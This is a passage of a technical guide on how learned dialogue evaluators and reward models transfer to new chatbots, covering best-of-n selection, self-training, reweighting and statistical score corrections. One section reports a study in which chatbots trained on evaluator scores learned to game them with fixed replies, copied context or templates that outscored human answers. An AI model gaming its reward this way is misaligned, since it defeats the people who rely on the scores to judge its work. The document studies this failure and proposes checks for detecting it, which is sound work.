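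| 25 common words removed | 4.6 | 2.80 | 60% |
| Longer list of common words removed | 4.2 | 2.69 | 38% |
| Only nouns, pronouns and verbs kept | 2.78 | 2.80 | 57% |
| Words jumbled | not rated | 2.73 | 47% |
| Some words repeated at random | not rated | 2.70 | 38% |
| Replaced by "fantastic! how are you?" | not rated | 3.18 | 87% |

The average human rating was two points lower for replies reduced to nouns, pronouns and verbs than for replies without punctuation, while ADEM's average was 0.05 lower. ADEM also reacted strongly to changes that mattered little to people. Its scores with and without punctuation had a correlation of only 0.55, whereas repeating words at random left the order of its scores almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.91).

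The RoBERTa evaluator seems more robust. Zhao and colleagues found no fixed reply that it always scored highly, though they don't describe how they searched. Its scores correlated with ratings of grammatical correctness at only 0.09, compared with 0.37 for people's appropriateness ratings. This matters little if every reply is grammatical, but could matter if the new generator is a small model with plain sampling.

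A developer can test transfer by editing replies from both generators to make them worse. If the evaluator scores the original above a jumbled copy for 95 percent of the old generator's replies but only 80 percent of the new one's, it is probably less reliable on the new generator. A good result is weaker evidence that the evaluator transfers, because telling a sentence from scrambled words is much easier than choosing between two sensible replies.

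### Searching for high scores

Sai and colleagues also searched for replies that ADEM would overrate. For each context, they searched about 470,000 tweets from customer-service conversations for the one with the highest ADEM score. The selected tweets averaged 3.93, compared with 2.75 for the real replies. They also tried a faster search, using ADEM's gradients to calculate a response vector that would score highly and then looking for tweets with similar vectors. The tweets it found averaged 3.62.

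People gave an average rating of 1.9 out of 5 to 250 of the replies that ADEM scored highest. In one conversation, someone mentions getting over a cold. ADEM gave 2.9 to a sympathetic reply that people rated 5, and 3.9 to a tweet about where to get something autographed, which they rated 1. These results show that a bad reply can get the top score in a very large search. They don't prove that ADEM was worse than random choice, because few of the tweets would have suited any particular conversation.

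### Generators trained against an evaluator

Training a generator on an evaluator's scores is a more efficient search. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022), Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues used six evaluators as reward models for the chatbot BlenderBot on three datasets. The score was the only reward, with no penalty for drifting far from the chatbot's original replies. For each combination of evaluator and dataset, they did ten runs of 7,500 updates each and analysed the highest-scoring run.

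In 13 of the 18 combinations, the chatbot ended up giving one fixed reply whatever the context. In three it copied the context, sometimes with small changes such as replacing "you" with "I", and in two it filled a template with words from the context. With MAUDE on DailyDialog, the fixed reply wished the other person luck and then asked, "What kind of car did you get?"

These are the DailyDialog scores. The evaluators use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable:

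| Evaluator | BlenderBot before training | People | Trained chatbot's strategy | Context copied unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE | 0.664 | 0.898 | 0.985 (fixed reply) | 0.921 |
| ATT | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.435 (fixed reply) | 0.0002 |
| BlenderBot's language model | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.239 (fixed reply) | 0.233 |
| USR, word-prediction part | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.505 (fixed reply) | 0.811 |
| USR, retrieval part | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 (copying) | 0.998 |
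| USR, full version | 4.951 | 7.904 | 7.091 (template) | 9.429 |

Across the three datasets, the chatbot's strategy outscored people in 15 of the 18 combinations. (The human figures may contain a copying error. On two datasets, five of the six are identical to those of a retrieval model.)

An evaluator can agree well with human ratings of ordinary replies and still give a high score to a bad chatbot. The rank correlations between USR's retrieval part and human ratings were 0.52 to 0.61 on the three datasets, among the best of the six evaluators. But on two of those datasets, it gave a nearly perfect score to a chatbot that repeated the conversation back to the user. The ordinary replies in the correlation test probably included few copies of the context, so the test could not reveal this problem.

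Copying the context scored higher than people on all three datasets under the full version of USR. Training failed to find this better exploit, and the trained chatbot scored below people on two of the datasets, which is why Deriu and colleagues thought the full version was more resistant. An unsuccessful attack is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is safe to train on.

This failure shows signs that can be detected without labels. In one run, the average score rose from 0.78 to 0.92 while the most common reply went from almost none of the output to 94 percent of it. Deriu and colleagues used simple rules to detect the three strategies. If one reply makes up more than 70 percent of the output, the chatbot is giving a fixed reply. If the average BLEU score between context and reply is above 0.2, it is copying the context. Little repetition of whole replies, a small vocabulary and some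 overlap with the context together suggest a template. These rules identified the strategy in 13 of the 18 cases, and Deriu and colleagues had to read the replies in the other five. Current chatbots could find subtler exploits that such rules would miss, so it's worth having people also compare replies from before and after training.

### Why a few samples are safer

Selection can only send a reply that the generator has produced. If the generator has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the reply MAUDE scores highest, best-of-seven selection will send that reply at most seven times in a million, whereas training the generator on MAUDE's scores can make it almost certain.

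Researchers measure the size of such changes with the KL divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the original generator and $\pi$ is the result of selection or training, it is

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

For best-of-n selection, the usual formula is $K_n = \log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.1 for seven candidates. Raising a reply's probability from one in a million to 94 percent requires a $K$ of at least 12.8, which would take about 950,000 candidates.

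Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the strain on the evaluator in another way. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of replies whose score is higher than a share $u$ of the generator's replies to the same context. The expected quality of the chosen reply is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ moves toward the highest scores:

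| Candidates | $K_n$ | Half of the chosen replies come from the top |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | 9.4% of scores |
| 32 | 2.5 | 2.1% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 0.27% |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 0.0085% |

With seven candidates, the evaluator mainly has to be accurate on roughly the best tenth of replies. A fault limited to the top 0.01% would hardly matter until there were thousands of candidates. If $Q$ never falls as $u$ rises, adding candidates can't make selection worse.

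### Where selection starts to fail

In practice, harm from selection seems uncommon at moderate $n$, but it can start almost immediately. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using up to 32 candidates. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were at least as good as the average. The other six combinations were all in programming. Eurus-RM-7B did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three other models did worse than random choice from the start, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points by 32 candidates.

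They also found a failure that depended on the input format. The reward model Tulu-3 8B chose among up to 256 answers to maths problems with no clear loss of accuracy. When it received only the answers, its accuracy peaked at four candidates and then fell by 6.0 points. The drop largely disappeared when they masked the question but kept the original chat format, so the missing question was not the whole explanation. An evaluator could therefore rank a new generator's replies poorly because they arrive in a different format, even if the replies themselves are fine.

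Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how selection can help at first and then do harm. Correct answers usually score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often vary more. With few candidates, the higher average decides the outcome. With many, the top score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer that the reward model has badly overrated. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c < \sigma_w$, the wrong answers catch up at about $n^\star$ candidates, where

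$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, $n^\star$ is about 270,000 when the standard deviations differ by 0.2, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and 23 when they differ by 0.4. A new generator could therefore make $n^\star$ much smaller just by producing bad replies of an unfamiliar kind, which the evaluator scores more erratically.

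Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop sampling in time without labels. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores for one question and treat the higher one as the scores of correct answers. This improved accuracy on problems where more sampling was harmful, but it needs at least 32 candidates, and chat replies don't divide neatly into correct and incorrect. Gui and colleagues had less success with scores alone. When they used the spread of the top scores to predict where a limit on $n$ would help, they did worse than guessing. Measures that used labels worked much better, and among these, ordinary pairwise accuracy did about as well as their special measure for the top scores.

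The amount of training data also limits how much optimisation an evaluator can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters. They then used the small models to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The largest improvement they achieved grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, going from 720 comparisons to 7,200 raises the upper limit on improvement by only about 15 percent, even if every comparison is relevant to the prompt. Their training and test responses came from the same generator, so an evaluator reused on a new generator would probably support less optimisation.

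None of these three studies used human ratings of conversational replies. For a chatbot that chooses among seven candidates, they suggest the risk is small but worth checking. A developer can generate 32 candidates for each of several dozen contexts and have people compare one of the four highest-scored replies with a random one. If people don't prefer the high-scored replies, adding candidates is likely to make the chosen replies worse. Having people rate all 32 would also show the result for every smaller $n$, but not for any larger one.

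### Diagnostic table

Several causes can produce the same sign, so the last column gives a check that helps to separate them.

| Observation | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| New replies differ from the old in length, format or topic | Too few training labels for such replies | Have people rate a small sample of the unfamiliar kind |
| Scores follow length more closely than before | Shortcut feature | Compare the evaluator with people on pairs of similar length |
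| Order changes when formatting is stripped | Shortcut feature, or an unfamiliar input format | Score all replies in the format used in training |
| Scores bunch more tightly on the new replies | Similar replies, or an evaluator that can't separate them | Have people compare the highest-scored and lowest-scored candidates in 50 contexts |
| Correlation falls when human-written replies are left out | Dependence on the reference response | Score again with a different reference |
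| Jumbled replies often outscore the originals | Little sensitivity to word order or meaning | Repeat on the old generator's replies to see whether the problem is new |
| The same score goes with different human ratings for two generators | System dependence | Compare average human ratings at equal scores |
| A judge favours a model from its own family | Self-preference | Repeat with a judge from another company |
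| Chosen replies get worse as $n$ grows | Errors among the highest scores | Have people compare high-scored candidates with random ones, and lower $n$ meanwhile |
| Scores rise during training while replies become repetitive or echo the context | The generator is exploiting the evaluator | Read the most common replies, and have people compare them with those from before training |

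## Improving transfer and correcting scores with a few new labels

If an evaluator ranks a new generator's replies inaccurately, the developer can often improve the results without labelling thousands of replies. Some methods need no new labels, and others need about a hundred.

### Varied training data and pretrained models

A developer can guard against poor transfer at no extra cost by spreading the original labels over many generators, but has to plan this before buying the labels. Zhao and colleagues' 720 training labels covered 20 sources of replies, or about 36 per source. With so many sources, a new generator's replies are less likely to be unlike those in the training data, and the evaluator gains less from learning patterns specific to one generator.

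Training on more varied conversations does not always improve an evaluator. In *MDD-Eval*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2021) retrained three existing evaluators on conversations from four datasets combined. Averaged over six test sets, USL-H's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.347 to 0.369, but GRADE's fell from 0.394 to 0.379 and USR's from 0.358 to 0.317. USR's correlation rose from 0.367 to 0.491 on DailyDialog replies but fell from 0.571 to 0.174 on PersonaChat replies. These evaluators learned mainly from unrated conversations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer combines human ratings of several generators.

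Building the evaluator on a pretrained language model is a safer choice. Zhao and colleagues trained two evaluators on the same 720 ratings, neither of which used a reference response. The correlation with human scores was 0.43 for the evaluator built on RUBER's older network and 0.64 for the one built on RoBERTa.

Further pretraining on conversations has less consistent benefits. DEB, which was also pretrained on more than 700 million Reddit conversations, averaged 0.407 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. A RoBERTa evaluator trained on the same labelled dialogues, but not on the Reddit conversations, averaged 0.371. All of DEB's advantage came from one test set, which was about films. On the other five, DEB averaged 0.358 and the RoBERTa evaluator averaged 0.368.

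### Self-training with MDD-Eval

Zhang and colleagues also tried *self-training*, in which one evaluator labels new data and a second learns from those labels. Their method, MDD-Eval, has three steps.

The first step was to train a teacher model, based on RoBERTa, to classify replies as relevant, random or adversarial. It was trained on DailyDialog++, a dataset of 11,429 contexts with five replies of each kind. Adversarial replies share words or meaning with the context but don't suit it. People wrote the relevant and adversarial replies.

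Next, they collected unlabelled conversations from DailyDialog, ConvAI2, EmpatheticDialogues and TopicalChat, and made many new replies to each context:

- Translating the original reply into German and back gave a paraphrase, and the chatbots DialoGPT and BlenderBot wrote further replies. Most of these served as relevant examples.
- Deleting, shuffling or repeating words gave damaged replies. A language model also filled in blanks in real replies, which often made them subtly wrong. These were mainly adversarial examples.
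- Replies from other conversations served as random examples. Some of these came from the chatbots too, so a student could not simply learn that a chatbot's style means a good reply.

The teacher labelled every reply, and Zhang and colleagues discarded those labelled with less than 70 percent confidence. They used 600,000 of the remaining examples, which numbered about 2.6 million.

Finally, they trained a student on the teacher's labels by minimising

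$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$$

The first term penalises the student for disagreeing with the teacher's labels. The second penalises it for changing its prediction when the reply changes slightly. The third trains it to predict hidden words, so that it learns the language of the new conversations. The student's score for a reply is the probability it assigns to the relevant class.

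These are the rank correlations with human scores:

| Test set | Teacher | Student | Best earlier evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.501 | 0.579 | 0.533 (GRADE) |
| PersonaChat | 0.528 | 0.621 | 0.583 (GRADE) |
| TopicalChat | 0.218 | 0.520 | 0.423 (USR) |
| EmpatheticDialogue | 0.345 | 0.374 | 0.395 (DEB) |
| Films | 0.383 | 0.537 | 0.649 (DEB) |
| Twitter | 0.249 | 0.227 | 0.301 (D-score) |
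| Average | 0.371 | 0.476 | 0.407 (DEB) |

Nearly half of the average gain comes from TopicalChat, which was new to the teacher but was included in the student's unlabelled conversations. The student did slightly worse than the teacher on Twitter, which was not included in those conversations. Zhang and colleagues also chose test sets on which most existing evaluators already did fairly well, so the results may be too optimistic for harder test sets.

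The experiment mainly tests new kinds of conversation. The DailyDialog row comes closest to testing a change of generator alone, because the teacher had trained on human-written replies to DailyDialog contexts and the test replies come mostly from Zhao and colleagues' 18 generators. There, a student trained only on the teacher's labels scored 0.482, slightly below the teacher. Predicting hidden words raised this to 0.546, and the penalty for unstable predictions raised it to 0.579. Zhang and colleagues did not add these two terms to the teacher's training, so the teacher might have improved as much without self-training.

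Still, 0.579 is a good result for an evaluator that used no ratings of those generators. Zhao and colleagues' evaluator, trained on 720 labelled replies from them, had a rank correlation of 0.66 on 90 of the same replies (95 percent interval about 0.53 to 0.76). The ratings seem to have helped more on PersonaChat, where Zhao and colleagues' evaluator had a correlation of 0.76 and the student had 0.621.

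A developer could use the same method with unlabelled replies from the new generator. The main risk is that the student copies the teacher's mistakes. MDD-Eval's student gave a high score to "I don't know" in a conversation where people thought it inappropriate. The teacher had learned to recognise replies that don't fit their context, and a bland reply fits almost anywhere. If the new generator uses greedy search and often gives such replies, self-training could make the evaluator more confident when it wrongly scores them highly.

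### Reweighting old labels

If the developer can calculate how likely each generator was to write each labelled reply, the old labels can be reweighted to resemble the new generator's output. Suppose 80 of 100 labelled replies are short and 20 are long, and the new generator writes 40 percent short replies and 60 percent long ones. Counting each short reply half and each long reply three times gives the right proportions. The general form of this *importance weight* is

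$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

where each $\pi$ is a generator's probability of giving reply $y$ to context $x$. If $\ell(y)$ is the evaluator's error on a reply, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}[\ell(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}[w(y)\,\ell(y)]$$

so minimising the weighted error on old replies also minimises the expected error on new ones. For a pair of replies, the weight is the product of the two replies' weights. The human preference cancels out of the formula, because people should judge the same two texts the same way whichever generator wrote them.

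Weighting helps most when an evaluator is too simple to score every kind of reply accurately and can improve on some kinds only by getting worse on others. It matters less for a large evaluator trained on plenty of labels.

Weighting also reduces the effective number of labels to $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is only 50 in the example with 100 replies. The loss is usually much larger for real replies, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with length. If the squared ratio averages 1.1 per token and the tokens are independent, 720 labelled replies are worth about 107 unweighted ones when each has 20 tokens, and less than one when each has 100.

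A change of decoding scheme can make reweighting impossible. Greedy search gives only one reply per context, so reweighting its labels cannot cover the other replies that sampling could produce. If the change is from sampling to greedy search, every labelled reply except the greedy one gets a weight of zero. Reweighting is more practical when moving from plain sampling to nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. Any reply that contains an excluded token gets a weight of zero, but at least 35 percent of ten-token replies should remain usable on average.

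Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied importance weights while training a generator. They first trained a reward model on pairs of replies from the original generator. After training the generator on 100,000 samples, they retrained the reward model on the same pairs, weighted toward the updated generator, and continued. A larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people and also judged the results. This table shows how often it preferred the trained generator's output to a reference text:

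| Task and generator | Standard training (PPO) | With reweighting, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains were smaller for the chatbots, and only the first row averages several training runs.

The weights probably didn't cause most of the improvement. Training normally penalises a generator for moving far from its original version. After each round, Ackermann and colleagues changed the penalty to measure distance from the latest version instead. In a separate run on summaries, the new penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent. The full method reached 68.6 percent with two rounds and 71.7 percent with three. Differences of a few points could be chance, since win rates in the first row varied by about two points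 between runs.

The weights were also almost equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 to control their variance. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Powers up to 30 times larger also beat standard training, with no clear trend. The method worked with full weights in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions instead of text, so the theory is sound. But the language experiments provide little evidence that reweighting itself makes a reward model transfer.

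The method also needs the original generator's probability for every labelled reply. A developer who no longer has that model, or who bought replies through a service that doesn't return probabilities, can't calculate the weights. Saving the probabilities and decoding settings when collecting labels is therefore worthwhile, though buying some new labels will usually be more reliable than reweighting old ones.

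### What 100 labels can do

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, about 100 labelled replies worked nearly as well as all 720. Collecting four ratings for each of 100 replies would cost roughly $20 to $70 on Prolific.

But the training and test replies came from the same mixture of generators, so this result shows how many labels an evaluator needs from the source it will score. It does not show that an evaluator trained on 100 labels from old generators works on a new one, or that updating an existing evaluator with 100 labels from the new generator closes the transfer gap.

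Labeling 100 of the new generator's responses is a reasonable first step, provided the evaluator has already been trained on unrated conversations, as the study's evaluator was.

Replies from a single good generator may require more labels than the mixture did, because they differ from each other in subtler ways. The test set of 90 replies was also too small to detect a modest loss, such as a drop in correlation from 0.64 to 0.60.

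The developer must then decide how to combine old and new labels. Singh and colleagues' continued training closed less than half of the gap for each judge, so it makes sense to compare an evaluator trained further on the new labels with one trained from the start on both sets. With only 100 new labels, the old ones would dominate unless the developer gave the new ones more weight.

The same labels can't both train an evaluator and provide a fair test of it. A developer with 100 labeled replies can divide them into five groups of 20, keeping replies to the same context together. The developer then trains five evaluators, leaving out a different group each time, and tests each evaluator on the group it was not trained on. Even then, a correlation of 0.60 on 100 replies has a 95 percent interval of about 0.46 to 0.71, which is narrow enough to detect a failure but too wide to choose between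 two similar evaluators.

### Which replies to label

Labelling a random sample is a sensible default, but a developer training a pairwise evaluator can choose more informative pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studied a common procedure in which a generator produces N replies, a judge picks the best, and the training pair consists of that reply and one of the others.

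Increasing N makes the preferences clearer. Let $F(x,y)$ be the share of the generator's replies that are no better than $y$. If the rejected reply is an independent random draw and no single reply is very common, the reward that the evaluator should learn is approximately

$$r(x,y) = (N-1)\log F(x,y) + \text{constant}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reply at the 90th percentile of quality has a 67 percent chance of beating one at the 45th percentile when N = 2 and a 99 percent chance when N = 8. A small error in the evaluator is less likely to reverse their order when N = 8.

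But with a larger N, more of the labels go to comparisons that involve excellent replies, and few go to comparisons between mediocre ones. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B replies, a reward model trained on 2,048 labels with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 labels with N = 2. With synthetic data, N = 2 eventually did better than N = 8, but this did not happen with the Llama replies.

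The labels came from another reward model, which can easily pick the best of 16 candidates, but a person would have to read all 16. A knockout tournament among them takes 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that it needs at most $\log_2 N$, or four, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, 2,048 labels would require 30,720 comparisons, compared with 8,192 for the larger dataset.

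A large N can still save time if one person instead reads the context once and then all the candidates. In Zhao and colleagues' DailyDialog data, contexts average 47.5 words and replies 11, so the smaller set of labels would require reading about 458,000 words and the larger one 569,000. For the much longer TopicalChat contexts, the saving would be nearly half. These figures don't account for the difficulty of keeping 16 replies in mind, which could make people's choices less reliable than the reward model's.

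The quality of the candidates also matters. According to Pukdee and colleagues' theory, an evaluator learns to separate two replies more clearly if many candidates fall between them in quality. They tested this by varying the share of candidates at different quality levels. For safety, where the evaluator must separate harmful from acceptable replies, adding low-scoring candidates helped and adding high-scoring ones hurt. For maths problems, too many excellent answers also made the evaluator worse.

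A developer who wants to block bad chatbot replies should label many mediocre ones. For best-of-n selection, the training pairs should include close choices between good replies as well as easy choices between good and terrible ones.

The developer can also choose labels one at a time, using earlier answers to choose the next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) does this to rank language models, choosing which two models people compare next. Labels chosen this way are not a random sample, so simply averaging them can give the wrong result. The paper's method accounts for how the comparisons were chosen, and its confidence intervals remain valid even if its model of human preferences is wrong. Without such a method, the developer needs a separate random sample for testing.

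### Correcting a generator's average

If a developer only needs to know how good a new generator is on average, they can use a few labels to correct the evaluator's average score without retraining the evaluator.

Suppose the evaluator scores 2,000 replies from the new generator and gives them an average of 3.9. People rate a random 100 of these replies and give them an average of 3.4, while the evaluator's average for the same 100 is 3.8. The evaluator overrates these replies by 0.4 points, so the corrected average for all 2,000 is 3.9 − 0.4 = 3.5.

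The corrected average is higher than the people's own 3.4 because the evaluator scored the labelled sample 0.1 lower than the full set. This suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly worse replies than usual. How much to adjust for this depends on how well the evaluator agrees with people. Let $\bar{h}$ be the average human score on the $n$ labelled replies, $\bar{s}_n$ the evaluator's average on the same replies and $\bar{s}_N$ its average on all $N$. The general estimate is

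$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{h} - \alpha\left(\bar{s}_n - \bar{s}_N\right)$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ ignores the evaluator, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the simple correction. The two evaluator averages have the same expected value, so the term in brackets is zero on average. Any fixed $\alpha$ therefore gives an unbiased estimate, however biased the evaluator is. Statisticians call this the *control variate* method.

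To find the best $\alpha$, let $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviations of the human and evaluator scores, and $r$ their correlation within this generator. The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n} + \left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)\left(\alpha^2\sigma_s^2 - 2\alpha r\sigma_h\sigma_s\right)$$

It is smallest when $\alpha = r\sigma_h/\sigma_s$, which gives

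$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n}\left[1 - r^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\right]$$

When the evaluator scores many more replies ($N$) than humans label ($n$), the variance falls to $1 - r^2$ times its value with the human scores alone, where $r$ is the within-generator correlation between evaluator and human scores. A correlation of 0.64 reduces the variance by 41 percent, and one of 0.3 reduces it by only 9 percent. If the evaluator scores only the labelled replies, so that $N = n$, it doesn't reduce the variance at all.

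The next table applies this to the example, using standard deviations of 1.42 for the human scores and 1.26 for the evaluator's, as in Zhao and colleagues' test. The ranges are 95 percent intervals.

| Estimate | Correlation 0.64 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores alone | 3.40 ± 0.28 | 3.40 ± 0.28 |
| Simple correction | 3.50 ± 0.23 | 3.50 ± 0.31 |
| Best weighting | 3.47 ± 0.22 | 3.43 ± 0.27 |

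With a weak evaluator, the simple correction is less precise than ignoring the evaluator. The best weighting avoids this. A developer has to estimate $\alpha$ from the labels, which introduces a small bias, but at this sample size this bias is usually much smaller than the random error.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) introduced this method to the evaluation of generated text in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They proved that no unbiased estimate based on the same scores has a lower worst-case variance. In practice, the method reduced the number of human judgments needed for summaries and answers to questions by only 7 to 13 percent.

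One reason was that their automatic measures, mostly based on word overlap, agreed poorly with people. The other was disagreement among the raters. If $\rho$ is the evaluator's correlation with the average opinion of many raters, and $\gamma$ is the variance between raters divided by the variance in quality between replies, the method divides the number of ratings needed by

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

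For ratings of a summary's overall quality, $\gamma$ was 1.00, so even an evaluator that perfectly predicted the average opinion would only halve the number of ratings needed. When people edited the summaries instead, and the number of edits served as the score, $\gamma$ fell to 0.36. But editing cost about $0.40 per summary, compared with $0.15 for a rating, and it measures something slightly different.

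Noisy raters do not mean that several people should rate each reply. For a fixed number of ratings, the average is more precise if each rating covers a different reply. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, one rating for each of 400 replies gives a variance 44 percent lower than four ratings for each of 100. (Training or testing an evaluator is another matter, since several ratings make each label more reliable.)

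Current evaluators should save more labels if their correlation within one generator is high. By the earlier estimate, detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two generators takes about 790 rated replies from each. With a within-generator correlation of 0.64 and many unlabelled replies, about 470 from each would be enough. Zhao and colleagues' correlation of 0.64 came from a mixture of generators, however, so their evaluator may not achieve this saving on a single one.

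The developer has to calculate the correction separately for each generator. Von Däniken and colleagues point out that the control variate avoids system dependence because it uses human and evaluator scores from only the generator being evaluated. Subtracting the old generator's 0.4 points from the new generator's average would reintroduce system dependence.

### Correcting language-model judges

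The same idea, called *prediction-powered inference*, is now common in work with language-model judges. It combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a large unlabelled one. For an average, the original version is the simple correction, and a later version, PPI++, also chooses the weight $\alpha$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that human labels alone give an imprecise result, while the judge alone gives a biased one, partly because judges tend to avoid extreme ratings.

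An alternative is to estimate the judge's error rates and use them to correct its pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of good replies and 30 percent of bad ones. If it passes 54 percent of a generator's replies, the share of good ones is (0.54 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 40 percent.

The two methods behave differently if the labels are for the old generator's replies. Suppose 80 percent of those replies were good. The judge would have passed 78 percent of them, so the simple correction adds two points. For the new generator, this raises the judge's pass rate from 54 to 56 percent, though only 40 percent of the replies are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrections are unreliable if they assume a "pass" is equally likely to mean a good reply in both datasets. Working backward from the error rates avoids that assumption, but it requires the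 judge to have the same error rates on both generators. Since these can differ, labelling a random sample of the new generator's replies is safer than using either method with old labels.

*DIAL* (2026) combines verdicts from as many as 21 judges with a few human comparisons. The usual statistical model often had no finite solution when it was fitted to the few human comparisons alone. This can happen when a chatbot has won all its comparisons, because the fitted score then rises without limit. Adding the judges' verdicts solved the problem. When the judges' verdicts were also scarce, the version of the method that worked better used the human comparisons to adjust the judges' consensus.

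Developers can also spend more of the labels on replies where they expect the judge to be wrong, as long as they know each reply's chance of selection. If reply $i$ has a probability $q_i$ above zero of being labelled, and $z_i$ is 1 if it was labelled and 0 otherwise, an unbiased estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[s_i + \frac{z_i}{q_i}\left(h_i - s_i\right)\right]$$

A labelled reply that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times, to represent similar replies that nobody labelled. Very small selection probabilities can make the estimate unstable, so every reply should have a reasonable chance of selection.

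All these corrections adjust a generator's average score but don't change the order of its replies. Subtracting 0.4 from every score leaves the same reply on top, so it can't improve best-of-n selection from one generator. If the candidates come from several decoding schemes, subtracting a separate correction for each scheme can change which reply scores highest. This removes the evaluator's average bias toward one scheme, but the evaluator will still make the same mistakes in ranking replies from the same scheme.
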